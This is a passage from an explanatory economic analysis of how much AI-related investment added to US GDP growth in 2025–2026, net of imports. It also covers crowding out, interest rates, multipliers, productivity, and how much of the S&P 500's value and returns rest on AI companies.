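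The gap suggests that the weight removes too many imports, because most of the recent growth has come from servers, which very few households buy. Stockpiling probably also explains part of the gap, since a computer in a warehouse counts as an import but not as a final sale. BEA's measure rose to 0.37 points in the second quarter of 2026, possibly because companies were installing machines they had imported during the winter.

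### Chips that the accounts may miss

Official statistics can also understate AI's contribution. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may record some AI servers as intermediate inputs (goods used up in production) when they should count as investment. An imported server should leave GDP unchanged. If statisticians record a $300,000 imported server as an input, imports rise but investment does not, so measured GDP falls by $300,000.

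Chip design creates another gap. The accounts subtract the full price of an imported server, including Nvidia's profit on chips it designed in the United States. They should also record Nvidia's earnings from the design as a US export of services, but Carpinelli and colleagues note that they may not capture all of these earnings. If they miss some, the official figures attribute some of the value created in California to Taiwan or Mexico. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of either error, so it is hard to know how much correcting them would raise the net figures.

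Economists also disagree about how to remove inflation from imports before subtracting them. If the dollar value of server imports rose by 40% while prices rose by 5%, the real increase would be 33%. If prices rose by 20%, the real increase would be only 17%, and the calculation would subtract about half as much. Knightley used a price index for electronic components, which rises quickly when chips are scarce. For example, the price of South Korean exports of DRAM, a type of memory chip, rose by 21% between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the index that Soto and colleagues reproduce. A server also contains a case, a power supply and cooling equipment, whose prices have probably risen less. Knightley's choice may therefore understate the real growth in imports and overstate AI's net contribution.

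### The third quarter of 2026

BEA's investment categories allow a rough estimate for the third quarter. Information processing equipment and software together made up about 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025. Higher spending on computers had added nearly half a percentage point to that share by early 2026. Software investment was roughly three times computer investment in 2025, which puts software at about 2.4% of GDP and information processing equipment at about 2%.

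Investment in information processing equipment grew 8.3% in the third quarter, an annual rate of 37.4%, according to the first estimate. This investment was about 2% of GDP, so it added 0.02 × 4 × 8.3, or about 0.7 percentage points, to annualised GDP growth. Software investment, about 2.4% of GDP, grew 2.3% in the quarter and added 0.024 × 4 × 2.3, or about 0.2 points. Data centre construction was less than 0.2% of GDP, so even a 5% increase would have added only 0.04 points. The gross contribution of all three was roughly 0.9 points.

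TrendForce's *United States* (2026), which republishes BEA data, shows that business equipment contributed 1.16 points in the same quarter, up from 0.8 in the second quarter. The series title includes "software", but 1.16 points is about what equipment alone would contribute at its 20.9% growth rate. If the figure covers only equipment, more than half of it came from information processing equipment and the rest from things like aircraft, vehicles and factory machinery.

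Imports probably cancelled most or all of the 0.9 points. In *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), Menzie Chinn compared investment in computers and software with imports of computers, peripherals and semiconductors, and found that they were about equal. He used BEA's second estimate, which raised both. On this measure, AI-related investment added almost nothing to growth in a quarter when GDP grew at 4.3%. Chinn's chart shows quarterly rates, so its bars are about a quarter the size of the annualised contributions that most other economists report, but this doesn't affect the balance between investment and imports.

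Euler's analysts estimated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth, nearly half of the 3.21 points that all net exports subtracted. The same equipment adds to investment or inventories when it arrives, so the estimate does not support Kommersant's conclusion that AI investment was holding growth back. Euler also counted semiconductors and components, some of which go into products such as cars and phones instead of data centre equipment. The 1.5 and 0.9 figures therefore cover different sets of goods, and one cannot be subtracted from the other.

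Stockpiling may have made the import figures unusually high. A 15% tariff on polysilicon products, such as the ingots and wafers used to make chips, was due to take effect on 4 December, and Kommersant linked the surge in imports to that date. The surge appears to have continued into the fourth quarter. Early figures for October show that the goods trade deficit rose to $149.5 billion from $135.1 billion in September and that imports of capital goods increased, according to Econbrowser.

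Baker (2026) noted in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Companies' spending on this equipment therefore grew much faster than their real investment in it. Baker called the growth in investment almost entirely an AI story, which is a fair description of gross spending but not of spending after subtracting imports.

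### Why the published estimates disagree

In the best-known estimate, Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). At the low end, Goldman Sachs put AI investment's contribution to growth in 2025 at about zero, mainly because so much of the equipment was imported.

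| Source | Period | Investment counted | Imports subtracted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, in Fortune | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | No | 92% of growth |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First three quarters of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Yes | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 points; about 20% of growth |
| Goldman Sachs | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | About zero |
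| Barron's | Q4 2025 | Computers, networking, software, R&D | No | 1.5 points |
| Soto and colleagues | Q4 2025 | Computers, software, data centres, power | In part | 0.14 points (0.75 before imports) |
| Soto and colleagues | Q1 2026 | Computers, software, data centres, power | In part | 0.73 points (1.18 before imports) |
| Knightley, broad measure | Year to Q2 2026 | Information processing equipment, software, data centres | No | 50.2% of growth |
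| Knightley, preferred measure | Year to Q2 2026 | Computers, software, data centres | Yes | 36% of growth |
| Econbrowser | Q3 2026 | Computers, software | Yes | About zero |

Furman's estimate and the one by Carpinelli and colleagues cover the same two categories over similar periods, so imports explain most of the difference between the estimates. For the first quarter of 2025, subtracting imports reduced the contribution from more than one percentage point to about 0.3. The investment bank Evercore ISI found the same effect for the first half of the year. It estimated AI's share of growth at 70% before subtracting imports, and its estimate after subtracting them was close to that of Carpinelli and colleagues.

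The 20% figure looks slightly high. The three quarterly contributions add up to 1.1 points. GDP growth in those quarters was −0.6%, 3.8% and 4.3%, or 7.5 points in total, so the share was closer to 15%. Pantheon Macroeconomics, a research firm, reached a similar result, attributing 0.3 points of the 2.5% average growth over the same nine months to AI-related sectors, according to Fortune. The Federal Reserve figures for those quarters are higher, averaging 0.64 points after imports, mostly because Soto and colleagues subtract only part of the imports.

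Software probably explains why Goldman Sachs found that AI added almost nothing to GDP growth in 2025, while the Federal Reserve figures average 0.52 percentage points. Without software, the Federal Reserve average drops to 0.21. Subtracting imports in full would reduce it further, and BEA's final sales of computers contributed only 0.01 points that year. An estimate near zero is reasonable for AI hardware but harder to defend for AI as a whole, because some of the software companies bought was surely AI software, most of it made in the United States.

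Knightley's 36% and Chinn's zero are closer than they look. GDP grew by a little over 2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so 36% of that growth is about 0.8 percentage points. Knightley's full-year figure smooths out the effects of stockpiling, while Chinn's covers one quarter of very heavy imports. Knightley subtracted net imports (imports minus exports), whereas Chinn subtracted all imports of the goods he chose. Chinn's earlier calculations also found that AI investment and imports roughly cancelled out, except in the second quarter of 2026, the last quarter in Knightley's year.

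Knightley's estimate depends on what he counts. When he narrowed his definition from all information processing equipment to computers, the share fell from 50.2% to 44%, mainly because this excluded items such as medical instruments and photocopiers. Subtracting net imports reduced it to 36%. He then rounded down to about a third because some of the spending has nothing to do with AI.

Other estimates are quoted without the period they cover or their treatment of imports. Apollo has put AI's contribution to GDP growth at 1.3 percentage points, and the investment research firm Morningstar has put it at 0.4. The Federal Reserve has figures close to both, 1.18 points before subtracting imports in the first quarter of 2026 and 0.42 after subtracting them in the third quarter of 2025. The Apollo and Morningstar estimates may therefore conflict much less than they seem to, depending on the periods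 they cover and whether they subtract imports.

Economists can also measure what each industry produces instead of what buyers spend. Carpinelli and colleagues summed the value added of computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design, and found that these industries contributed 0.5 and 0.7 percentage points to GDP growth in the first two quarters of 2025. That is about 40% of growth in the first half, well above their estimate from spending. These industries produce services for customers as well as equipment and software for new data centres, and much of their output has no connection with AI.

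### When a share of growth misleads

Dividing AI's contribution by GDP growth gives misleading shares when growth is close to zero. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that AI-related investment added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025, after subtracting imports. The data they used showed GDP shrinking at a 0.6% rate, so AI's share of growth would have been −50%, a meaningless figure for a category that was growing. Brown reported that BEA has since revised growth for that quarter to 0.1%, which would make the same 0.3 points 300% of growth.

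Revisions to GDP growth alone can change a contribution's share of that growth. For the fourth quarter of 2025, BEA (2026) first reported growth of 1.4%, and its third estimate was 0.5%. By November 2026, Brown gave the figure as 0.2%. The Federal Reserve note's contributions for that quarter are very different shares of growth depending on which figure is used.

| GDP growth in Q4 2025 | 0.75 points before imports | 0.14 points after imports |
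|---|---|---|
| 1.4%, first estimate | 54% | 10% |
| 0.5%, third estimate | 150% | 28% |
| 0.2%, as of November 2026 | 375% | 70% |

Barron's reported that AI equipment accounted for more than two-thirds of growth, based on the first estimate. After revisions, that share is far above 100%. A contribution in percentage points is safer to quote because it changes much less when BEA revises the rest of the economy.

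AI's share of growth depends on which measure of growth is the denominator, even when the underlying estimates are the same. The economics blog MishTalk calculated that AI-related spending added 1.52 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2026. That was 76% of GDP growth as first reported, 95% of the growth in final sales, which leave out changes in inventories, and 54% of the growth in final domestic sales, which also leave out trade. The blog treated the 95% as the most meaningful figure. But final sales subtract imports, so they are a suitable denominator only if the AI contribution is also net of imports. A gross contribution should be compared with domestic sales, because both count spending wherever the goods come from.

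Furman calculated the 92% by dividing AI's contribution before subtracting imports by GDP growth after subtracting them, for a half-year in which growth was weak. Growth averaged 1.6% in the first half of 2025 by the figures available at the time, so 92% implies a contribution of about 1.5 percentage points. The latest rates Brown reported for the two quarters, 0.1% and 4%, average about 2%. If the contribution stayed the same, AI's share would now be about 72%, even before subtracting imports.

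The figure has also changed meaning as others repeated it. Furman measured all information processing equipment and software, but the Richmond Fed's magazine attributed the 92% to "AI investments" and said these now contributed more to overall economic activity than consumer spending. That can only be true of growth, since the categories Furman measured were about 4% of GDP and consumer spending was about two-thirds. Even for growth, the comparison depends on whether imports are subtracted. The research firm Renaissance Macro estimated in August 2025 that data centres had contributed more to growth that year than consumers had. After subtracting imports, Carpinelli and colleagues found that consumers contributed more in each of the first three quarters. Consumers added 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 percentage points, while technology investment added 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2.

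Furman thought that without the boom, growth in other sectors might have made up for about half of what AI investment added, so he did not claim that the economy would have stood still.

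## Judging what growth would have been without AI spending

Without the AI boom, people would have put some of the money, labour and materials to other uses, so subtracting AI's contribution from GDP growth does not show how fast the economy would have grown. Furman calculated that everything except information processing equipment and software grew at a rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*). Furman's rough guess is that other sectors, helped by lower interest rates and electricity prices, would have made up half of the loss, which puts growth without the boom at about 0.9%.

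The boom has also prompted other spending. In an interview transcribed in Buyside Digest's *Half Of U.S. Growth Is Just Data Centers & AI*, Furman said that without the boom, Americans would have imported fewer chips and invested more in real estate, but would also have spent less, because high share prices encourage consumption and construction. On balance, he attributed roughly half of growth to data centres.

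Economists use the term "counterfactual" for the economy that would have existed without AI spending. Nobody can observe it, so any estimate depends on assumptions about how much other investment AI spending has displaced and how much additional spending it has caused.

### Construction and home building

If AI spending displaces other investment, the effect should be easiest to see in construction, because data centres, offices and homes all need electricians and concrete. In the year to June 2026, spending on data centre construction rose 46%, while other private nonresidential construction fell 7.9%, according to Glass Magazine's *June Nonresidential Construction Spending Up on Strength of Data Centers* (2026). By August, data centre construction was 73.2% higher than a year earlier, and other private construction was down about $88 billion at an annual rate, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.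 Data Center Construction Rises 73.2% as Other Private Construction Falls* (2026). Data centre construction rose another 8.6% in September, as Obando (2026) reported in *Data centers kept nonresidential construction spending positive in September*.

However, other construction fell by about three times as much as data centre construction rose. Data centre construction is only about 0.2% of GDP, or a little over $60 billion a year, so its 73% rise added less than $30 billion. If data centres caused the whole fall, each extra dollar spent on them displaced about three dollars of other building.

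Weak demand probably explains much of the difference. In July contractors faced weak demand for most types of project, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *Construction Spending Declines In July From June And A Year Earlier* (2026), whereas they would be turning customers away if data centres were outbidding everyone else for builders. Private nonresidential construction also peaked in April 2025, the month the government announced its main tariffs, which made imported materials more expensive and factory plans riskier.

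Some builders have still moved to data centre work. Gross profit margins on data centre construction are more than twice those on non-technology projects, according to research by the Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle, reported in Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). A contractor with one crew of electricians therefore has good reason to send it to a data centre. Baker cited widespread reports of businesses unable to find construction workers in some parts of the country, but noted that deportations had also reduced the workforce. Workers can be scarce around the big sites while there is too little work elsewhere.

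Home building faced high interest rates before the latest rise in mortgage rates. According to Baker, mortgage rates rose by more than a percentage point in the year to October 2026, mostly in the last two months, so that rise cannot explain the declines of 2025. Rates were already high in 2025 because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich 2026, Minneapolis Fed) gives this as one reason why housing investment has shrunk as a share of GDP. Housing investment grew at a 2.8% rate in the second quarter of 2026, when the AI boom was well under way.

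### Interest rates

If AI has raised interest rates, it could have displaced investment unrelated to AI. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds, which influences mortgage rates and company borrowing costs, reached 5.34% in early October, its highest since 2002, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because it led investors to expect faster growth. They thought inflation and government deficits mattered more.

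Others blame AI for much more. In *AI Versus Everything Else*, Krugman (2026) called it the main cause of higher long-term rates. National Mortgage News' *AI is driving up treasury yields* (2026) reported that many investors and analysts think heavy AI borrowing is straining the market's capacity to absorb debt. A Reuters columnist attributed part of the rise to the oil shock from the war with Iran but thought AI investment was perhaps the larger force. Baker doubted this and suggested that rates rose because investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher.

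The economist Robin Brooks blames the budget deficit for higher yields. In *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, Brooks (2026) compared how much each sector of the economy saves and borrows. Around 2000, non-financial companies switched from saving to borrowing to pay for the technology boom. In the first quarter of 2026, they were still net savers, while the government borrowed heavily. This makes it hard to treat AI as the only cause, but AI could still have a smaller effect, because companies leave less for other borrowers when they save less, even if they remain net savers.

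His second test used the fall in AI shares in early November. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) argued that long-term yields should have dropped if AI had been holding them up. Two-year and ten-year yields did fall that week, but the market-implied rate for ten-year borrowing starting a decade later did not. The test is weak because a bad week for shares does not cancel companies' plans to build or borrow. The ten-year yield, which did fall, also matters more than that later rate to someone taking out a mortgage today.

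Rindels and Mericle also estimated that AI borrowing had raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points and reduced non-AI investment by perhaps $10 billion, compared with about $600 billion of AI investment in 2026. Axios published those figures in August, before the autumn jump in mortgage rates. Baker estimated that the ten-year yield rose by roughly one percentage point over the year. At the same ratio of lost investment to higher rates, non-AI investment would be about $40 billion lower if AI caused a fifth of that rise, and $200 billion lower if AI caused all of it. Neither figure includes lost homebuilding.

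Business investment has responded little to interest rates in recent years. Menzie Chinn noted in Econbrowser's *The Sustainability of AI Investment amidst High Interest Rates* that it kept growing through 2022 and 2023 while the Federal Reserve raised rates. Krugman explains that AI companies keep investing despite high rates because chips lose value so quickly that interest is a small part of the cost of owning them. Interest is a large part of the cost of a house or office block that lasts fifty years, so higher rates mainly affect buildings.

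### Dearer computers and a flat total

After decades of decline, computer prices are now rising fast, which is the best evidence that AI demand is squeezing other buyers. Tariffs may have contributed, but Korean export prices for memory have also risen steeply, and US tariffs do not raise those. Horwich reported that Apple had raised the price of the iPad Air by 25% and that Nintendo was raising the price of its Switch 2, both because of the cost of memory and storage.

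Companies outside AI have been buying little new equipment. Investment in computers and communications equipment rose at a 61% rate in the fourth quarter of 2025, while investment in other equipment fell at a 17% rate, according to a Pantheon Macroeconomics analysis reported in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026). AI's demand for chips explains some of the fall, since cars and factory machines also contain them. It cannot explain all of it, because Pantheon's analyst called the fall broad-based. Uncertainty over tariffs would also make a company put off buying a new lorry.

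Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that total private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018. Yet by the third quarter of 2025 information processing equipment, software and data centres made up a third of business investment, the highest share since 1947, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?*. Total investment would stay flat as a share of GDP if AI investment had completely displaced other investment, but also if high interest rates and tariffs happened to reduce other investment while AI investment was rising.

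Krugman contrasts the AI boom with the 1990s, when he says technology investment and other investment rose together because foreign money poured into the United States. He saw no such inflow in the data available when he wrote. But a trade deficit always comes with a net inflow of foreign money, because foreigners who sell more to the United States than they buy from it receive assets in exchange. The third-quarter deficit, published later, was close to a record. Buying a server built in Taiwan also takes no American electrician away from another job, so it can displace American investment only by competing for savings.

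### What the investment count leaves out

The investment count leaves out the computing that finished data centres sell, which adds directly to GDP only when final users, such as households, governments or foreign customers, buy it. Carpinelli and colleagues assumed that final users buy a large share because few other companies had adopted AI. That assumption looks doubtful because, as Horwich noted, nearly 90% of companies surveyed by the consultancy McKinsey in 2025 said they were using AI. Exports were also adding little. US exports of computer services, which include cloud computing, ran at $82 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025, up 11% from a year earlier. That increase, about $8 billion, is less than 0.03% of GDP.

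Carpinelli and colleagues' estimate from industry output does include these sales, because it measures what technology companies produce, not what buyers invest. By this estimate, those industries contributed about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second, or about 40% of growth in that half-year. The share drops to about 29% with the revised GDP figures Brown reported, if the industry contributions have not changed.

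Computer systems design contributed 0.38 points, more than half of the second-quarter figure, but the industry's programmers and consultants also do work unrelated to AI, such as installing payroll systems. Computer manufacturing added 0.17 points and data processing 0.14. The estimate excludes the builders and power companies that serve data centres. It also doesn't show what growth would have been without AI spending, because many of the programmers would have found other work.

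### Multipliers

GDP counts the wages and profits of AI's American suppliers once, in the price of what they sell. The investment count leaves out what those people buy next. An electrician who earns $3,000 wiring a data centre may spend $1,000 of it at local businesses, whose owners and staff then spend a third of that, and so on. If people spend a fraction c of each extra dollar of income on American output, the total effect of one dollar of new spending is

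1 + c + c² + … = 1 / (1 − c)

This total is the spending multiplier. When c is one third, it is 1.5, so the electrician's $3,000 adds $4,500 to GDP.

Multipliers are smaller when the economy has few idle workers. New spending then pushes up prices and wages, and the Federal Reserve may raise interest rates to contain inflation. Krugman similarly argues that crowding out matters only near full employment. In a slump, extra spending gives other companies more customers and can raise their investment. With unemployment low and inflation high in 2026, we should expect small multipliers and considerable crowding out.

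Chinn applied multipliers to the end of the boom in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). Suppose AI investment and the imports that go with it both fall. The change in GDP is then

ΔGDP = kᵢ × ΔI − kₘ × ΔM

where ΔI and ΔM are the changes in investment and imports, and kᵢ and kₘ are their multipliers. Chinn found that AI investment and imports have been about the same size, so if their multipliers are also similar, the two terms nearly cancel. For example, if investment falls by $100 billion, imports fall by $90 billion and both multipliers are 1.5, GDP falls by only $15 billion. If the multiplier for imports is 1 instead, GDP falls by $60 billion.

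Textbook models usually treat the two as equal, because a dollar spent abroad creates no American income to spend again. About 90% of equipment for high-technology sectors comes from abroad, according to *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* by Fiori, Lipa and Nuenninghoff (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board. Hardware spending therefore has little multiplier effect in the US, although software and construction are mostly American.

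Past technology booms raised output more than one might expect given the imports. Using data from 1993 to 2019, Fiori and colleagues estimated the effects of a typical advance that made capital goods cheaper. Investment rose by about 2% over the first year, and output gradually rose by around half a percentage point. Private investment was about 18% of GDP, so the increase in investment was worth only about 0.4% of GDP, less than the gain in output. Part of that gain came from higher productivity as companies used the new equipment. The comparison with today is loose, because the method identifies such advances by a lasting fall in the relative price of capital goods, and computers have been getting more expensive.

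### One example with two assumptions

If GDP grew by 2.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, AI-related investment, by Knightley's narrower definition, contributed about 1.0 percentage point of that growth before subtracting net imports and 0.8 points after.

If AI spending displaced no other investment, growth without it would have been 2.2 − 0.8 = 1.4%. If half of it displaced other projects, Americans would otherwise have spent an extra 0.5 points of GDP on things like homes and offices. Assuming those projects needed no imports, growth without AI spending would have been 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.9%, so the boom added only 0.3 points. A multiplier of 1.5 would change both results.

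| Assumption | Added by AI | Growth without AI | Added by AI, multiplier of 1.5 | Growth without AI, multiplier of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No displacement | 0.8 points | 1.4% | 1.2 points | 1.0% |
| Half displaced | 0.3 points | 1.9% | 0.45 points | 1.75% |

If half of AI spending displaced other spending, such as construction, AI's contribution to growth would fall by more than half, because builders use mostly American labour and materials while much AI hardware is imported. If half of the displaced spending would also have gone on imports, the boom would have added 0.55 points before any multiplier.

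Half is probably a high estimate of the share of AI's increase that displaced other investment. The increase was about one point of GDP, or $310 billion, so AI would have had to displace about $155 billion of other investment in a year. Other private construction fell by $88 billion, which would account for only 28% of AI's increase even if AI caused all of the fall. But other construction and equipment might have grown in a normal year, in which case the true loss is larger than the measured fall.

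The example would make AI look worse if it used figures from the third quarter of 2026. AI investment added roughly 0.9 percentage points to GDP growth before imports, and by Chinn's measure imports cancelled nearly all of that. If half of the AI spending had displaced domestic projects, GDP would have grown almost half a point faster without the boom. But stockpiling may have inflated the import figure, and some of the displaced spending would also have gone to imports, so this quarter is a poor basis for general conclusions.

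### Productivity so far

AI would matter more than any of these figures suggest if it were already raising output per hour in other industries. Horwich checked three measures of economy-wide productivity and found no boom up to early 2026. The measure that adjusts for how intensively companies use their workers and machines has drifted down since 2024. In information services, where adoption should be fastest, output per worker jumped in 2023, fell for four quarters and rose again through 2025, but these changes were all within the normal range of the past 20 years. The sector also makes up only about 6% of GDP.

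Baker expected productivity growth of slightly over 2% for the third quarter of 2026, well short of the pace in the 1990s technology boom. Goldman Sachs' *What is the US economy's potential growth rate?* is more encouraging about technology and related sectors, which have contributed much more to productivity growth than other sectors over the past five years. The bank's economists think AI probably explains some of this, but the five years include time before ChatGPT's release.

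Weak figures at this stage are not unusual. Electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and companies often become less productive at first while they retrain staff and reorganise work. The costs come sooner. In the third quarter of 2025, capital spending by the largest technology firms exceeded their operating earnings for the first time, as Lenzu (2026) of the New York Fed noted in *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises*.

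The accounts may also miss some of the gains. Goldman Sachs economists think companies are starting to spend as much on software and on reorganising work around AI as on hardware, according to Semafor's *AI spending likely higher than suggested, analysts say*. Official statistics usually treat this spending as a running cost. If companies devoted an extra $150 billion of staff time to such projects in a year and statisticians counted it as investment, measured output would be about 0.5% higher for the same hours of work.

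## Measuring how much of the stock market rests on AI companies

AI investment is at most 5% of GDP, but AI companies make up a much larger share of the stock market. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla, which investors call the Magnificent Seven, account for about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of roughly 500 large American companies.

That third is a share of market value. People who say the market depends on AI companies may instead mean the companies' share of its returns (gains or losses over some period) or profits. In 2025 the seven companies accounted for about 34% of the index's value at year-end, 41% of its return over the first nine months and about 24% of its expected profits.

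### Share of market value

A company's weight in the S&P 500 is its market value divided by the index's total, counting only shares that the public can trade. The Magnificent Seven together made up 34.3% of the index in December 2025, up from 12.3% in 2015, but Yardeni QuickTakes' *S&P 500 With & Without The Magnificent-7* (2025) gave 31.7% for the same month.

The index provider's data fit the higher figure better. The ten largest constituents made up 39.7% of the index on 28 November 2025 (S&P Global, 2025). The seven companies usually fill eight of those ten places, because Alphabet has two classes of shares. If the seven made up 31.7% of the index, the other two constituents would have to make up 8%. Broadcom, usually the largest company outside the seven, made up only about 2.6% in March 2026, according to Westmount Fundamentals' *S&P 500 Top 10 Stocks by Weight 2026* (2026).

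The rise from 12.3% overstates how much more concentrated the market has become, because investors grouped these seven companies together after their shares had soared. Some of the largest companies of 2015 have since shrunk, and Tesla did not join the index until late 2020. Comparing the ten largest companies at each date is fairer. The top ten held about 38% of the index on 30 June 2026, some ten percentage points more than the leaders of the dot-com boom, according to Chase's *The 'Magnificent Seven' effect* (2026). That is slightly less than in November 2025, so concentration had stopped rising before the autumn market fall.

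US500's *S&P 500 Companies By Weight* (2026) lists Nvidia at 7.78% of the index on 7 May 2026, Apple at 6.41%, Microsoft at 4.59%, Amazon at 4.36% and Alphabet's two share classes at a combined 7.19%. Meta and Tesla together made up about 5% in March. If their weights had not changed much by May, the seven companies made up about 35% of the index that month.

### Share of returns

A company's contribution to an index's return is its weight at the start of the period multiplied by its own return:

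cᵢ = wᵢ × rᵢ

The contributions of all the companies add up to the return of the index. Suppose one company starts at 8% of an index and falls by 50%, while everything else falls by 5%. The company takes 0.08 × 50 = 4.0 percentage points off the index and the rest take off 0.92 × 5 = 4.6, so the index falls by 8.6%, and the company has caused almost half of the loss. By the end its weight has shrunk to 4.4%, and using that weight by mistake would roughly halve the calculated contribution.

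In *Nvidia Is the Biggest Bet in Your Index Fund*, Mauck (2026) applied the rule to the morning of 5 November 2026, when Nvidia fell 5.23% and the S&P 500 was down 1.81%. Using a weight of 7.58% from March, he calculated that Nvidia took 0.40 percentage points off a fund that tracks the index. Nvidia's weight had risen and fallen a good deal since March. Over months or years, analysts account for changing weights by applying the rule to each day and linking the results.

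Shares of a return can be as misleading as shares of GDP growth. In the week to 2 October 2026, the S&P 500 fell by 20.69 index points while Nvidia added 24.99, according to *Beneath the Index*, a pseudonymous newsletter (Der Stieg, 2026). Nvidia's share of that week's return was −121%, a meaningless figure. It is more useful to say that the index would have lost about 46 points if Nvidia's price had not moved.

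JPMorgan estimated in autumn 2025 that AI-related companies had produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Capital Group's *Fresh breadth?* (2025) seems to contradict this, finding that companies outside the Magnificent Seven produced 59% of the return in the first nine months of 2025. Nvidia produced 20%, Microsoft 14%, and the other five together 7%.

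Both estimates can be right because JPMorgan's period includes 2023 and 2024, when the seven companies produced most of the return. JPMorgan's AI-related category is also wider, and includes chip companies such as Broadcom that Capital Group counts among the other 493.

The shift away from the largest companies continued in 2026. By the end of July, the S&P 500 had risen 10.1% for the year, but its 50 largest companies had risen only 3.0%, according to S&P Global's *2026年7月の米国株式市場の振り返り* (2026). A version of the index that weights every company equally had risen 13.3%. If the 50 largest made up about 60% of the index in January, they contributed 1.8 of the 10.1 points, and the other 450 companies contributed more than 80% of the return. Some of those smaller companies make chip equipment, storage or electrical gear for data centres, so these figures do not measure how much of the gain was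 unrelated to AI.

### Share of profits

The seven companies had about a third of the index's value but only about a quarter of its expected profits. Yardeni QuickTakes put their share of expected revenue at 24.4% and their share of expected profits at 12.7% in December 2025, but the two numbers look swapped. Capital Group reported that in September 2025 the seven traded at 31 times their expected earnings and the other companies at 20 times. At those multiples, the seven would have 33% of the market's value if they earned 24.4% of the profits, close to their actual weight. They would have only 18% if they earned 12.7%.

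In the second quarter of 2026, the seven companies earned 118.5% more than a year earlier, and the other 493 earned 31.8% more, according to FactSet's *Earnings Insight* (2026). Growth at those rates would raise the seven's share of total profits from a quarter to about 35%, matching their share of market value.

Some of that jump may not last. The seven beat analysts' forecasts by 66.2% overall, a very wide margin for such closely followed companies. Alphabet and Amazon contributed most to the growth of the whole index's profits, and both own stakes in Anthropic. Accounting rules can count a rise in the value of such a stake as profit, even though no cash comes in. To the extent that this happened, high valuations of AI developers raised the reported profits that investors use to justify the share prices of companies with stakes in them.

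### Which companies count

The share of the stock market that rests on AI companies can nearly double depending on which companies are counted. These totals for March 2026 use weights from Westmount Fundamentals. The weights may be slightly low, since Westmount gives Nvidia 7.08% and Mauck's fund reported 7.58% that month.

| Companies counted as AI companies | Share of the S&P 500 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta | 24% |
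| The same five plus Broadcom | 27% |
| Magnificent Seven | about 33% |
| Magnificent Seven plus Broadcom | about 36% |
| The whole technology sector plus Amazon, Alphabet, Meta | 45% |

Apple and Tesla account for almost nine percentage points of the Magnificent Seven's weight in the S&P 500, but the case for counting them as AI companies is weak. Apple spends far less on data centres than the hyperscalers, and the AI boom has raised the price it pays for memory. Der Stieg calculated that Apple added 11.58 points to the S&P 500 in the week to 16 October 2026, when technology shares led the index down by 152 points. The following week, Apple and Tesla together added 12.91 points while the index lost 35.76. Using the Magnificent Seven to represent AI would have offset those gains against the losses at Alphabet and Meta, making AI's part in the fall look smaller.

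Leaving out the companies that supply the AI boom, however, makes the measure too low. Micron contributed more than Nvidia to the growth of the index's profits in the second quarter of 2026, by FactSet's ranking. Oracle is not one of the seven either, though it is probably more exposed to an AI downturn than Apple because its order backlog depended heavily on OpenAI when last reported in detail.

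Power companies are harder to classify. Utilities rose 3.01% on 6 October, more than any other sector, as AI shares led the market to a record, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). But bond yields fell that day, which also tends to help utilities because investors buy them for their steady dividends.

The broadest lists of AI companies include those that only use AI. Chase cites 193 such companies in the S&P 500, chosen by 22V Research. Their expected profit margins average 19.5%, compared with 16% for the whole index. This gap does not show that AI raised their margins, because profitable companies may be quicker to buy it.

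Another way to choose which companies to count as AI companies is to see which shares fall when investors lose faith in AI. On 20 November 2026, an index of chip companies fell 10.73%, SanDisk about 16%, Micron about 14% and Broadcom about 12%, according to 楚楚 (2026), in *英伟达暴泻14%，Anthropic跌8.5%*. Apple fell about 2%, less than the market. Microsoft and Alphabet fell only a little over 2%, probably because they earn so much from office software and advertising. One day is too little evidence for a firm classification, but it suggests that a list of AI companies should include memory makers and leave out Apple.

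### The market fall of autumn 2026

The S&P 500 fell 11.6% from a record close of 7,818.93 on 6 October 2026 to 6,910.39 on 20 November. The Nasdaq Composite, which has more technology companies, fell 18.1%. Over the same period Nvidia fell 47.5%, Meta 24.1% and Alphabet 23.7%, according to *How AI bubble burst could hit millions of homeowners* (Carbonaro, 2026).

To find Nvidia's part of the fall, we can estimate its weight in the index on 6 October from Der Stieg's figures. Nvidia's 3.95% gain in the week to 2 October added 24.99 points to an index that started the week at 7,743.41, so its weight at the start was 24.99 / (7,743.41 × 0.0395), or about 8.2%. That week's gain raised the weight to about 8.5%. By 6 October Nvidia had risen roughly another 3%, against 1.2% for the index, which raised its weight to about 8.6%.

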